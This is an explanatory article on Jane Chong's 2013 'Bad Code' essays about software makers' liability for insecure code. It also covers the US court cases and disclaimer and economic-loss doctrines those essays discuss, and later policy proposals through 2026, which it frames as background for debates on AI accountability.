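# Jane Chong's "Bad Code" series on software liability as a precedent for AI accountability

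## What did Jane Chong argue in "Bad Code"?

Jane Chong's *Bad Code* (2013) is a series of five essays about who should pay when insecure software causes harm. Chong, an American lawyer, argued that software makers in the United States almost never paid, that their users did, and that Congress and the courts should move part of the cost back to the makers. The New Republic published the essays between 3 and 31 October 2013 on Security States, a feed it ran with Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Lawfare republished all five together on 4 November. People who debate whether AI companies should pay for the harm their products cause now treat the same legal history as a precedent, in the loose sense of a historical comparison. No court decision on software from those years settles the question for AI.

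Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It can arise from a contract, in which the parties agree to take on duties they would not otherwise have, or from a tort, a civil wrong other than a breach of contract for which the injured person can sue. Negligence is the tort that matters most to Chong's argument. To win a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm. Under strict liability, a seller can owe damages for a defective product however careful it was. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. Other flaws are bugs, and a program can have many of them without letting anyone break in.

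### Who was paying in 2013

Chong summed up the industry's attitude to its customers as "user beware." Companies shipped software early, often knowing that it had defects, and patched it afterwards. Users bought antivirus products and absorbed the losses. Judges generally enforced license terms that left the makers with almost nothing to pay. The security writer Bruce Schneier had earlier argued for changing this on economic grounds in *Liabilities and Software Vulnerabilities*. Users already pay for insecure software through security products, consultants and losses, Schneier wrote, so making manufacturers liable would redistribute those costs and improve the software as a by-product.

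Chong argued that the kind of harm software caused had changed by 2013. Lawyers first worried about embedded software that malfunctioned and injured someone, then about programs that people used to infringe copyright, and only later about vulnerabilities. A flaw in one product could now hurt people who had never bought it. Chong accepted from the start that this made it unreasonable to leave the whole cost with users. She also accepted that it made a liability rule harder to write, because a single vulnerability can compromise so many computers that full compensation might ruin the company responsible.

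Chong's historical model was car safety law. In the 1960s, American courts were reluctant to hold manufacturers responsible for designs that made crashes deadlier. Over the next thirty years, they came to require reasonable care in design and applied strict liability to vehicles with unreasonably dangerous defects. Congress also contributed to this change. In 1966, after the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had stirred up public anger, it passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave a federal agency the power to write and enforce safety standards. Chong took her reading of the Act from the law professor Jerry Mashaw and the lawyer David Harfst. In their account, policymakers had tried to improve safety by getting people to drive better, but under the Act regulators asked how to build vehicles so that crashes did less harm to the people inside. Chong wanted software policy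 to shift its focus in the same way, from users' habits to product design.

She also warned against relying too heavily on the comparison with cars. Defects in cars tend to threaten life or property, but software ranges from video games to aircraft navigation systems, and the harm from a vulnerability varies just as widely. She thought the analogy had helped split the debate between people who considered software too unusual for ordinary liability rules and people who thought existing contract and tort law was enough. The 1966 Act therefore supports the fairly modest claim that legislators can step in where courts hesitate and can regulate the product as well as the person using it, but it is a poor guide to what a software maker should owe, or to whom.

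### Safer software without perfect software

Chong agreed with opponents of liability that nobody can write flawless code, but she argued that this did not excuse software makers from all liability. Software could be far from perfect and still be much safer than what companies were selling. To explain why flaws are inevitable, she took three reasons from the security expert Gary McGraw: computers are increasingly connected, programs accept extensions that keep changing them, and systems have become too complex to check. She added the danger of monoculture, in which nearly everyone runs the same operating system and one flaw can expose nearly all of them.

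Chong's best-known figure is an estimate of 20 to 30 bugs in every 1,000 lines of commercial code, which she credited to the CyLab Sustainable Computing Consortium at Carnegie Mellon University. She cited it alongside the size of Windows XP, which has at least 40 million lines. At that rate, 40 million lines would contain between 800,000 and 1.2 million bugs. The estimate indicates only the scale of the problem, because Chong gave neither a date nor a method for it, and it counts all bugs, including those of no use to an attacker.

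The other figure supports her argument better. Qualys, a cloud security company, had found in data from 40 million scans that 10 percent of vulnerabilities accounted for 90 percent of exposures. If so, software makers could remove much of the danger by fixing a small share of the flaws. But the ratio seems to measure how often scans found a vulnerability, not how much damage it did. Both figures date from 2013 or earlier, as does the software they describe. Chong's best example, the buffer overflow, doesn't depend on statistics. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold, and an attacker may be able to use the excess to take control. Programmers knew how to prevent this flaw, but it remained among the most common serious vulnerabilities.

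Chong used aviation as evidence that a legal requirement can make software developers more disciplined. Makers of software for commercial aircraft had to meet a demanding safety standard, DO-178C, but makers of drone software did not. In 2010, a glitch made US Navy operators briefly lose control of a drone, which strayed into restricted airspace around Washington. The example shows that developers can follow a strict process when they have to, but not how much such a process would improve security. It concerns accidents, while security engineers face people who look for weaknesses on purpose, and a process that keeps an aircraft flying safely may not keep an intruder out.

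American courts had already heard the argument that manufacturers shouldn't be liable for failing to make a perfect product. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court rejected a claim about a station wagon that lacked protective side rails, reasoning that a manufacturer has no duty to make a car accident-proof. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another appeals court asked whether the company could have designed a car that reduced the injuries from a crash. Chong wanted judges to ask whether software makers could likewise have designed their code to reduce harm.

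Chong ended the second essay with an idea from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping hasty code to going into debt. He said it speeds up the work, provided the debt is soon repaid with a rewrite. Chong objected that a company has to repay money it borrows, but when it ships bad code, its users bear the consequences.

Chong relied on McGraw's diagnosis of the technology, but he did not support her remedy. In *Cyber Security and the Law*, a mailing-list exchange from the year before, McGraw (2012) said that software liability was "not the way to go" and asked his correspondent to imagine facing Microsoft's army of lawyers. He wanted the government to develop incentives for good engineering instead.

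### Why the market would not fix it

Chong's third essay uses the case of Mary Mallon, the New York cook known as Typhoid Mary, to explain why buyers don't demand better software even though insecure code is so costly. Mallon carried typhoid without falling ill and infected one household after another. Chong wrote that computer users resemble both Mallon and the families who hired her.

They resemble her partly because they do not feel the harm they pass on. Criminals assemble hijacked computers into botnets, networks that send spam, steal data or disrupt websites, while the owners notice little. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. Chong cited an expert estimate that 10 percent of US computers had been infected this way, and Microsoft's 2010 report of more than 2.2 million hijacked PCs in the country. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since Americans owned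 hundreds of millions of computers, but even the lower one supports her point.

Users also know too little to choose well. In a 2012 survey of about 350,000 people commissioned by Skype, 40 percent of adults said they did not update their software when prompted, and about a quarter skipped updates because they did not see the benefit. Users also have little power in the market. Mallon tried work as a laundress but went back to cooking because it paid better. Similarly, a dissatisfied software user may have no alternative, because security defects often stay hidden until a product has become the standard.

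Chong wrote that about 90 percent of successful exploits hit systems that users had not patched, which complicates her case for liability. Where patches were available, the maker had already fixed the flaw and the user had not installed the fix. Chong took this as proof that security policy should not depend on users' diligence, which seems right. A software company could fairly reply that users' failure to patch also limits what liability would achieve, unless the rules reward makers for shipping fewer flaws or making updates hard to miss.

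In this essay, Chong answered an objection from Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Harper had argued in 2005 that shifting liability to internet service providers would weaken users' habit of looking after themselves and suppress a growing market in security services. Chong replied that leaving security to users was like leaving New York families in 1906 to develop their own screening tests for infected cooks.

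Harper's article, "Against ISP Liability", was about internet providers rather than software makers. The digital-rights group EFF praised it for pointing out that liable providers would lock down the internet at the expense of their subscribers' privacy. Chong acknowledged that the market argument came up more often in debates about providers, but held that the same logic applied to software makers. That is fair for the point about self-help, but Harper also had a moral objection, which applies less well to software makers. In *How to regulate the Net?*, a message to the Politech mailing list, Harper (2005) called it simply wrong to hold people accountable for acts they did not plan, commit or take part in. An internet provider only carries the attack, but a software maker wrote the flaw that let the attacker in, so it has at least taken part in creating the danger, even if someone else committed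 the crime.

The day after Lawfare collected the essays, Paul Rosenzweig, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, restated Chong's case in economic terms in *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider* (2013). He imagined a railroad whose engines throw sparks into hayfields. If bargaining were free, the railroad and the farmers would reach an efficient deal whatever the law said. Because it isn't, he argued, legislators and judges should place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If spark arrestors cost $100,000 and each farmer loses $5,000 by leaving land empty, the railroad becomes the cheaper avoider once more than twenty farmers are affected. (The post says 100, which fits the $1,000 loss in an earlier version of the example.) Rosenzweig compared software users to scattered farmers who cannot organize and know less than the railroad does.

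Whether the comparison comes out against software makers depends on costs that nobody had measured. Rosenzweig cited an estimate of $100 billion a year in US losses from cybercrime and espionage. He suspected that fixing the code would cost less, but said the answer was unknown. The $100 billion includes losses that better code would not have prevented, and the cost of fixing code includes products that are delayed or never released. Chong's series doesn't supply the missing figures, which is the largest gap in her case.

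### The remedies

Part 4 surveys the doctrines that had kept users from recovering damages and concludes that new legislation or regulation was needed. The New Republic headlined it "We Need Strict Laws If We Want More Secure Software", but Chong did not call for strict liability across the board. The remedies she set out in the fifth essay rest mainly on negligence.

Chong argued that software makers' duties should depend on what the software is for. Code in life-critical systems and critical infrastructure would have to meet tougher standards than ordinary commercial products. Its makers would pay for harm from products that fell short of those standards, or for flaws they failed to fix in good time. To keep companies from escaping liability through their licenses, Chong also wanted limits on disclaimers, the contract terms by which a seller refuses to make promises about quality or caps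 what it will pay. She cited a House of Lords committee's 2007 recommendation that vendors be liable for proven negligence regardless of their license terms.

Chong argued that negligence in software should be judged by the process a company used to build its product. Counting vulnerabilities is misleading, since a high count may only mean that a program is popular and many people have examined it. A company that followed good practice, for example by commissioning regular independent audits or joining a security rating scheme, could raise that as a defense. A rule that protects any company that followed specified practices is called a safe harbor. Chong left open who would enforce the duties, with private lawsuits and government fines both possible, and cited with approval a 2006 Indiana law on data breaches that only the state attorney general could enforce.

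Chong saw no good argument for holding contributors to free, open-source projects liable, since anyone can inspect and alter the code. She also worried that liability would burden free speech, because code is a form of expression. But she thought a damaging breach could justify fines or compensation when a company gives away closed software and makes its money from users' data, because those users exchange their data for the software.

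Chong's open-source exemption is sensible, but her main reason for it fits badly with her third essay. Users who do not understand why they should install an update will not audit source code. The concern about speech and the fact that many contributors are volunteers are better reasons. Chong also did not discuss companies that build open-source components into products they sell, and neither of those reasons has much force in their case.

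### Grimes, Geer and the red button

Chong argued that liability would not have to destroy the software industry, as critics feared, because lawmakers could adjust it according to the software's use, its stage of development and the availability of its source code. She called it a straw man to object, as the computer security writer Roger Grimes had, that if all software has security bugs, every vendor, down to the one-person shop, would be liable for unintentional mistakes.

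That refutes the claim that every vulnerability would lead to a payout, but part of Grimes's worry remains. Negligence is liability for unintentional mistakes, at least careless ones. A small developer with a good defense still has to pay a lawyer to present it, and company size is not among the levers Chong described.

Dan Geer, a security expert whose paper on monoculture Chong had quoted, was a harder opponent. In *Cybersecurity and National Policy*, Geer (2010) had considered who should be responsible. He argued that making internet providers responsible would require them to inspect everyone's traffic, making software manufacturers responsible would require a digital Food and Drug Administration, and making the government responsible would require people to have a license to go online. He concluded that personal responsibility was "the worst choice, except for all the others."

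Chong answered that responsibility for security can be shared. People look after their own safety but still expect restaurants to serve safe food and the police to patrol. Similarly, providers could record suspicious traffic without reading everything, and software makers could owe limited duties. At the end of the series, she cited drug trials and food inspection as burdens that society routinely accepts. She and Geer therefore disagreed less about where vendor liability might lead than about how bad a digital version of the FDA would be.

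Chong slightly oversimplifies Geer's position when she summarizes it as saying that users should bear the costs of the insecure code they use. In the same essay, Geer wrote that market demand would not solve the problem and called software licenses an outrage that needed fixing. He held back because he feared that regulating software quality would send the business to China for good. Chong did not reply to that point.

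Nine months after Chong's series ended, Dan Geer endorsed vendor liability in his keynote at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August 2014. In the keynote, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, Geer (2014) said that religion and software were the only products free of product liability, and that software "should not escape for much longer." Peters (2014), in *Dan Geer Touts Liability Policies For Software Vulnerabilities*, reported the same day that some of his proposals would push much of the burden onto developers.

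The draft of the speech, which Kill Screen reposted, sets out a scheme Geer devised with the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp. Criminal law would continue to cover intentional damage. A vendor would owe at most a refund if it supplied complete, buildable source code under a license that let customers disable any part they distrusted. After a transition of no more than five years, every other vendor would be liable for whatever damage its software caused in normal use.

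This is tougher on closed software than anything Chong proposed. It has no test of carelessness, no defense for good practice, and no distinction between a video game and a flight control system. However, Geer had not entirely given up his older view. He and Kamp still preferred that users protect themselves, and they included the refund option to make that possible.

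## How did software makers avoid paying for faulty code?

The liability Chong proposed would have been a large change, because users who sued under existing law usually lost. In her fourth essay in The New Republic, she blames the license agreement, some of judges' ideas about software, and the economic-loss rule, which generally bars negligence and product-liability claims for purely financial loss. Most of that account is right, but several of the cases she relied on were still ongoing when she wrote, and few involved companies that had sold faulty software.

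### License terms

Buyers of mass-market software cannot negotiate the license. They accept it, disclaimers included, by clicking a button, opening a package or using the product. In the 1980s, some lawyers expected the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) to protect buyers from such terms. The UCC is a set of model laws on commercial dealings that every US state has adopted at least in part. It lets judges refuse to enforce unconscionable (grossly unfair) terms and sets requirements for a valid disclaimer. Chong quoted one commentator who predicted in 1985 that manufacturers would not be able to use the UCC to limit their liability, but in her view they had done exactly that. The UCC lets buyers and sellers set their own terms, on the assumption that they have roughly equal bargaining power, and from about the mid-1990s judges applied that assumption to software.

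The Supreme Court of Washington's *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000) shows what this could cost a buyer. Mortenson, a national construction contractor, had used Timberline's bidding software since at least 1990, and in July 1993 it ordered eight copies of a newer version through a local dealer. That December it used the program to prepare a bid for a project at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. The same error message appeared 19 times that day, but Mortenson submitted the bid anyway and won the contract. It then learned that it had bid about $1.95 million less than it intended. ENR's construction trade report *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* described the job as a $115 million hospital, so the error was less than 2 percent of the project's value.

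After Mortenson sued, an internal Timberline memo surfaced. Its author had recorded a bug in the program on 26 May 1993, almost seven weeks before Mortenson placed its order, and had concluded that the bug did not appear to be a major problem because it arose only under four unusual conditions. Other customers had run into it, and some had received a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer acknowledged that anyone who reproduced the four conditions closely enough could get Mortenson's error message. But the license capped Timberline's liability at the fee Mortenson had paid for the program. The cap covered negligence and strict liability claims as well as contract claims, even if Timberline knew such losses were possible.

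Mortenson said it had never seen the license and argued that its purchase order was the whole contract. It relied on *Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991), in which a federal appeals court refused to enforce a disclaimer on a software box because the parties had made their contract before the box arrived. The Washington judges instead followed *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which another appeals court enforced terms inside the package because the buyer could read them and return the software for a refund. They held that Mortenson had accepted the license by using the program, whether or not anyone had read it. They also held that the cap was not unconscionable, because the terms were in capital letters on every diskette pouch, Mortenson was an experienced buyer, and a defect discovered after the sale could not make the bargain unfair. Justice Sanders, dissenting, accused the majority of "blind deference"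 to the way software manufacturers preferred to do business.

The trial judge in the case had remarked that the ruling might have been different "if this case had arisen in 1985 rather than 1997," which strongly supports Chong's chronology. Still, Mortenson was a large business that kept using a program after repeated errors, and no hacker was involved. A consumer has a better chance of showing that a term is unconscionable. In 1998, for example, a New York court struck down a clause that required buyers of Gateway computers to pay $4,000 in advance for arbitration. But the same court held that the rest of Gateway's terms bound them, though they had received those terms only with the computer. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025), a survey and critique in the New York University Law Review, found that courts still routinely enforce software companies' limits on liability,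 even in contracts that customers have no power to change.

### Free services

Chong described three obstacles that would remain even without disclaimers. The first is that much software is free. A binding contract requires each side to give something in return, which lawyers call consideration, and a user who pays nothing may not meet that requirement.

Chong's main example was the networking site LinkedIn. In 2012 hackers posted about 6.5 million scrambled passwords (hashes) taken from its servers, and 60 percent were later cracked. Users sued, arguing that LinkedIn had broken its privacy policy's promise to protect their information with industry-standard technology. In March 2013 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, dismissed the suit. According to Law360's *LinkedIn Dodges $5M Privacy Suit Over Password Hacking*, he reasoned that LinkedIn had made the same promise to members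 who paid nothing, so paying members were buying "advanced networking tools" and not a particular level of security. Chong also cited 2011 rulings in suits against Facebook and Apple, in which two other federal judges in California held that consumer protection laws did not cover users of free services. Those suits were about companies choosing to share users' data, not about insecure code, but the same reasoning would leave free users without a claim under those laws after a breach.

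Davila first dismissed the LinkedIn case for lack of standing, which requires anyone suing in federal court to show an actual injury. Khalilah Wright, who had bought a premium subscription, then changed her argument. She said she had read the security promise before subscribing and would have paid less or nothing if she had known how weakly LinkedIn protected passwords. In the Northern District of California's *In re LinkedIn User Privacy Litigation* (2014), Davila let that claim go ahead under California's unfair competition law but dismissed her contract claim for good.

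LinkedIn settled for $1.25 million. The Washington Examiner's *LinkedIn settles class action over passwords leak* (2015) put the number of eligible premium subscribers at 800,000. According to MediaPost's *LinkedIn Data-Breach Settlement Gains Approval*, almost 50,000 of them were to receive about $15 each, and LinkedIn had to use stronger password protection for at least five years. On the whole this outcome supports Chong. The settlement paid nothing to free users. IAPP's *LinkedIn settlement approved* quotes Davila as noting that the claim was about overpaying for promised security and did not assert that the breach had necessarily harmed anyone. A company could therefore avoid even this kind of claim by promising less security.

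### The demand for perfect security

The second obstacle was that judges regarded some expectations of security as unreasonable. After hackers broke into Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor, banks sued to recover the cost of replacing cards and refunding fraudulent charges. In 2011 a federal court in Texas held that the banks could not reasonably have relied on any guarantee of "absolute data security." It drew on an earlier ruling that a jury could not reasonably find that a merchant had promised to prevent every intrusion.

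Chong thought judges' lack of technical expertise made this worse. In a 1986 bankruptcy case, a computer sold as Apple-compatible failed to run Apple software. The buyer relied on the implied warranty of merchantability, a promise of basic quality that the law adds to a sale. The judge said it was impossible to determine how incompatible the machine was because Apple sold thousands of programs, and found no breach.

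Chong drew her answer from *Evans* and *Larsen*, the two General Motors cases. The *Evans* plaintiff wanted side rails that many other cars already had, but the court replied that no manufacturer has to build an accident-proof car, which nobody had demanded. In *Larsen*, which concerned the steering shaft of a Chevrolet Corvair, General Motors again tried to make the case about crash-proof cars, but the judges refused. Chong wanted courts to follow *Larsen* in software cases and use the industry's best practices as the standard.

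One court had already drawn that distinction in the ruling that gave the Texas court its "every intrusion" wording. Hackers had stolen card data from Hannaford, a grocery chain in Maine, and its customers sued. According to InfoLawGroup's *Hannaford's Motion to Dismiss Victory for Merchants* (2009), the trial judge rejected an implied promise to prevent every intrusion but accepted an implied promise to take reasonable measures. In October 2011 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the customers' contract and negligence claims. *Anderson v. Hannaford* (2011), a summary by the law firm Proskauer, explains that a jury could find such a promise and that customers could recover what they had reasonably spent to limit their losses.

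Chong therefore quoted only the part of the ruling that favored the company. She was right that judges resisted implied warranties of security, since the Hannaford judge rejected that claim too. But the implied promise of reasonable measures is close to the standard she hoped courts would adopt. That promise applied to a shop that held its customers' card numbers, and would not have helped the customers sue whoever wrote the shop's software.

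### Blaming the hacker

The third obstacle is the idea that only the hacker is responsible for a breach. In 2011 hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation Network and stole the personal information of millions of customers. The following year, a federal court in California rejected a claim that Sony had misrepresented its security, because Sony's privacy policy had admitted that the security was not perfect. The court also rejected a claim of unfair business practices, reasoning that Sony had not profited from the theft. Chong called this a narrow view of profit, since software companies save money through careless work that makes attacks easier. She also feared that if judges looked only at the hacker, no user could prove causation in a negligence claim. The law professors Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig had proposed a new tort, the "negligent enablement of cybercrime," to address such difficulties.

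Three months after Chong's essay, the Sony judge ruled more favorably for the customers. In the Southern District of California's *In re Sony Gaming Networks* (2014), he held that Sony had a legal duty to take reasonable care of its customers' data and that they had adequately alleged a breach of that duty. He reached both findings even though criminals had carried out the attack. Courthouse News reported that he also thought Sony's statements about security, taken as a whole, might have been deceptive.

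Sony customers had brought 51 claims over a data breach, according to Perkins Coie's *Possibility of Future Harm* (2014). Eight survived, including claims under consumer protection laws in Florida, Michigan, Missouri and New Hampshire. In July 2014, Sony agreed to a preliminary $15 million settlement. The Washington Examiner's *Sony agrees to $15M settlement in data breach class action* (2014) described benefits such as a free game or a three-month subscription for customers who had not accepted Sony's earlier compensation offer.

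So the hacker's role was a weaker defense than Chong feared, but the negligence claims still failed, for two reasons. The first, which is missing from her list of obstacles, is that a plaintiff has to show a loss that the law recognizes, and people whose data has been stolen often have only a greater risk of loss. One Sony customer was paying about $9 a month for credit monitoring, but the judge refused to count this expense because the customer had not alleged any identity theft. Standing had been the problem in the first LinkedIn ruling, and the Hannaford trial judge had likewise dismissed claims because he considered the customers' injuries too speculative. The second reason was the economic-loss rule.

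### The economic-loss rule

Chong saw this rule as a much bigger threat to tort claims than the three obstacles. People can sue in tort if faulty software injures them or damages property other than the software itself. Those who have lost only money or data usually cannot, and most security breaches cause only that kind of loss.

The US Supreme Court explained the rule's purpose in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). It reasoned that the manufacturer is in the best position to bear the cost of unexpected injuries and spread it among buyers through the price. The Court preferred to leave purely financial losses to contract, because the buyer and seller can decide in advance who will bear them. A buyer might, for instance, accept a disclaimer in return for a lower price. The Court added that commercial dealings do not generally involve "large disparities in bargaining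 power." Chong objected that the disparity between a software company and its users is vast. Her objection is strong for consumers, since someone who clicks "I agree" cannot offer more money for a better warranty.

It does not dispose of the rule altogether, because the rule also applies between strangers. Musser explains that courts use it there for a different purpose, to prevent liability so extensive that a brief oversight could bankrupt even a wealthy company. Chong shared that concern from the start of her series. If legislators abolished the economic-loss rule for software, they would need another way to limit who could recover and how much.

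In *Hou-Tex* (2000), an oil and gas company claimed that its geological contractor's software supplier should have told the contractor about a bug and fixed it. A Texas court held that the economic-loss rule barred the company's negligence claims. In 2010 a federal judge in New York dismissed negligence and strict liability claims over defective software for the same reason, without considering whether the seller had a duty of care. Chong noted that the rule had spared courts from having to declare that software vendors owed no duty to make their code reasonably secure.

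For the same reason, a law that only banned disclaimers would help relatively few people. It would have helped Mortenson, which had paid for its software and could have pursued its warranty claims for the full loss. But users of free software might still have no contract to enforce, and people harmed through someone else's computer would have none. A paying customer with insecure software would still have to convince a judge that an implied warranty covered security. Any of them who sued in negligence for a financial loss would face the economic-loss rule.

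In the Sony case, a judge in the Southern District of California held that the user agreement did not rule out tort claims, because Sony's duty of care existed independently of it. But he still dismissed the negligence claims. Massachusetts law generally allowed no recovery without personal injury or property damage. California law made an exception for a "special relationship" between the parties, but he saw only an everyday consumer transaction between Sony and its customers.

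### The banks' second chance

The banks suing Heartland had no written contract with the company, so they had no disclaimer to overcome. The trial court still dismissed their negligence claim under the economic-loss rule. The Fifth Circuit revived the claim in *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* on 3 September 2013, eight weeks before Chong's fourth essay appeared, but Chong presented the suit as one the banks had lost.

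The appeals judges applied the law of New Jersey, whose highest court had relaxed the rule in a 1985 case, *People Express*. A fire at a railroad yard had forced an airline out of its terminal at Newark airport for twelve hours, and the airline sued the railroad for the business it lost. The New Jersey court held that a defendant can owe a duty to avoid causing financial loss to an "identifiable class" of people. Besides being able to foresee that someone would lose money, the defendant must have had reason to know what kind of people or businesses would be affected, roughly how many there were and what sort of loss they would suffer.

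The banks easily met this test because Heartland sent them card information as part of its business. Heartland did not face boundless liability because the number of banks was limited, and without a negligence claim the banks might have had no remedy.

The banks' victory was limited. Both sides agreed that Texas law would have barred the claim, and the judges left the trial court to decide which state's law applied. They held only that the rule did not defeat the claim at that early stage, before the banks had to prove anything. The banks had not appealed the dismissal of their other claims, so the passage Chong quoted about absolute data security still stood. Thirteen months later, Siegel (2014) reported in *Heartland Says Texas Law Bars Banks' Data Breach Claims* that Heartland was again asking for dismissal, this time under the law of both states.

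The decision is also limited evidence about software makers, because Heartland, Hannaford, Sony and LinkedIn all faced claims over the security of their own systems, not over programs they had sold. Heartland knew which banks would lose money if hackers stole its data. A company that sells an operating system to millions of people knows much less about who will suffer if it fails, so it could more easily argue that the victims were not an identifiable class. *Mortenson* and *Hou-Tex* are better evidence of how courts treated software sellers, and the sellers won both cases.

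### Where the immunity ends

Musser reached much the same conclusion as Chong twelve years later: software developers face essentially no tort liability for financial harm. However, the economic-loss rule varies considerably from state to state. In a 2014 case about a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal judge reviewed the law of eleven states and found that in six of them the rule did not bar the claims on their face. (Musser cites *People Express* as an example of a strict rule, which is hard to square with the Fifth Circuit's reading of it.)

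Developers can also be liable for physical injuries. Courts have allowed claims over a software flaw that made a heart monitor burn a patient's heart, and over a computer chip that made a truck stall in an intersection. Musser lists a third case, in which a baby monitor's alarm failed before a child died. The family lost because their expert evidence was inadequate, and the court accepted only that a similar claim with better evidence could proceed. In all three cases the code was part of a physical device, whereas most software sold on its own can cause only financial loss.

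Even physical injury does not guarantee a product liability claim. In *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs*, Lubin (2025) surveyed all fifty states and found that courts disagreed about whether software is a product.

Regulators can act where private plaintiffs cannot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has penalized companies that failed to take reasonable care of their systems. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court accepted that at least some poor security can be an unfair business practice. Musser notes that the FTC's settlements have required a fairly consistent set of minimum security practices, though its authority in this area remains in doubt. These cases give companies a reason to improve their security, but they do not compensate the people harmed.

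## Has software liability changed since 2013?

Chong argued in 2013 that software makers would keep escaping liability unless legislators or regulators stepped in. Her prediction has largely held in the United States, where Congress has passed no law that makes software companies pay for insecure code, although a federal commission drafted one in 2020 and the White House asked for one in 2023. The European Union has brought software under its product liability rules, but those rules exclude purely financial loss, the usual harm from bad software.

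### A commission, a strategy and no law

The most detailed official proposal in the US came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and outside experts that Congress set up to rethink national cybersecurity policy. In March 2020 it recommended making "final goods assemblers" liable for damage from known vulnerabilities they had left unpatched. According to Nextgov's *The Liability Plan to Hold Software Producers Accountable for Cybersecurity* (2020), a final goods assembler is the one company that is responsible for a finished product and licenses it to the user. The term covers makers of operating systems, applications, laptops and phones.

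The commission drafted a bill that July, and its text appears in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Legislative Proposals* (2022). Under the bill, a user could sue in federal court if an attack exploited a vulnerability that the company knew about or a public database listed, and the company had not released a patch within 90 days. The user would need to have suffered physical harm, property damage or an economic loss of more than $75,000, and would have to file an expert's report with the complaint. Damages could not exceed 15 percent of the company's revenue for the previous year.

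The draft would have overridden the economic-loss rule for large losses. Few consumers would have benefited, since hardly any lose $75,000 to a software flaw. The draft also asks much less of software makers than Chong did. A company could have skipped testing altogether and owed nothing, provided it patched each flaw within 90 days of learning about it. As Musser points out, anyone attacked within those 90 days would have received nothing, however careless the company had been when it wrote the code. The draft also has no clause to stop companies from using their licenses to make users waive the new right.

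Chong (2020) responded to the commission's recommendation in *The Challenge of Software Liability*, published that April, before the bill came out. She wrote that liability for insecure software was "already a reality" and that Congress had to decide whether to give it a coherent structure. She no longer described software makers as nearly untouchable, and she cited several settlements as evidence. The router maker D-Link had agreed to set up a security program after the FTC accused it of skipping basic tests and shipping devices with login details written permanently into the code. Cisco had paid $8.6 million over claims that it knowingly sold flawed video surveillance technology to government agencies. The credit bureau Equifax had settled for $575 million after a badly configured scanner missed a vulnerability for more than four months, in a case involving the data of about 147 million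 people.

These cases show that poor security had become expensive, but not that software makers had become liable to their users. Equifax was a user of the flawed software, not its maker. Cisco's settlement rested on laws against defrauding the government, which don't help ordinary customers. Chong was closer to the truth when she warned in the same essay that enforcement could become "a body without bones", with large settlements that frighten companies but little law defining what they must do.

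Chong thought known vulnerabilities were a sensible place for Congress to start. However, she cited an IBM estimate that they accounted for 30 percent of attacks, which implies that a law limited to them would not cover most attacks. For other flaws, she still held that a company's liability should depend on its practices. Facebook, for example, had blamed a 2018 breach on an unforeseeable interaction between three bugs. Chong wanted the law to take such a defense seriously and test it against industry standards.

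In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for legislation to make software vendors liable, with a safe harbor for those that followed good practice and no liability for open-source developers. No legislation followed. The Record's *The struggle for software liability* reported in late 2024 that the government had adopted about 80 percent of the Solarium Commission's 82 recommendations, with liability a notable exception. White House officials were still consulting lawyers, developers and companies, and expected to finish by the end of March 2025, but President Biden left office that January. Wiley Connect's *After the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's Successful Run, What's Left to Do?* also lists the proposal as unfinished and notes that it would need legislation.

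The software industry had lobbied against it. BSA, its trade group, told The Record that companies worried about liability would have less time for more valuable work. The industry also maintained that customers could negotiate the security they wanted, which is hard to accept after *Mortenson*. Industry representatives had a stronger objection, that it was unfair to punish a company for a flaw that a criminal had deliberately exploited.

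The Biden administration made some progress through federal purchasing. Under a 2021 executive order, companies that sold software to the government had to attest that they had developed it securely, and a false statement could expose them to a fraud claim. But a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, and in June 2025 President Trump revoked much of a later Biden order that had added to these requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) describes this as reversing the effort to impose stricter security rules on federal software suppliers.

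Trump's own cyber strategy, published on 6 March 2026, moved further from Chong's position. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that it departs from the 2023 plan to shift liability toward developers. The strategy promises to "address liability" in a sentence about reducing the cost of regulation, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, so the phrase seems more likely to mean protecting businesses from lawsuits than exposing software makers to them. The government had promised an action plan, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) reported that it did not appear to have been released with the strategy.

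### What would count as bad software?

Supporters of liability also disagree about what the law should say. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed the disagreement in DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024). They collected 171 articles, essays and blog posts and studied the 123 that were relevant and accessible, which dated from 1967 to 2023. Two readers recorded whether each article endorsed, criticized or only mentioned each choice about the law's design.

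Product liability came up in 97 articles and negligence in 95. Of the 86 articles that discussed both, only seven endorsed both, and neither approach had come to dominate over the decades. The articles agreed more on two of Chong's positions. Thirty-four endorsed using secure development standards to define companies' obligations. Only nine discussed open-source developers, and none of those supported making them liable. *Bad Code* was the only work in the sample to discuss code audits or penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system, as part of a liability scheme.

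The researchers also found that writers wanted liability for different reasons. In 56 articles the goal was to compensate victims, in 41 it was to make companies improve their security, and 25 of these articles had both goals. The two goals can conflict. A safe harbor, like Chong's defense for companies that follow good practice, gives companies a reason to be careful but leaves their customers without compensation when something still goes wrong.

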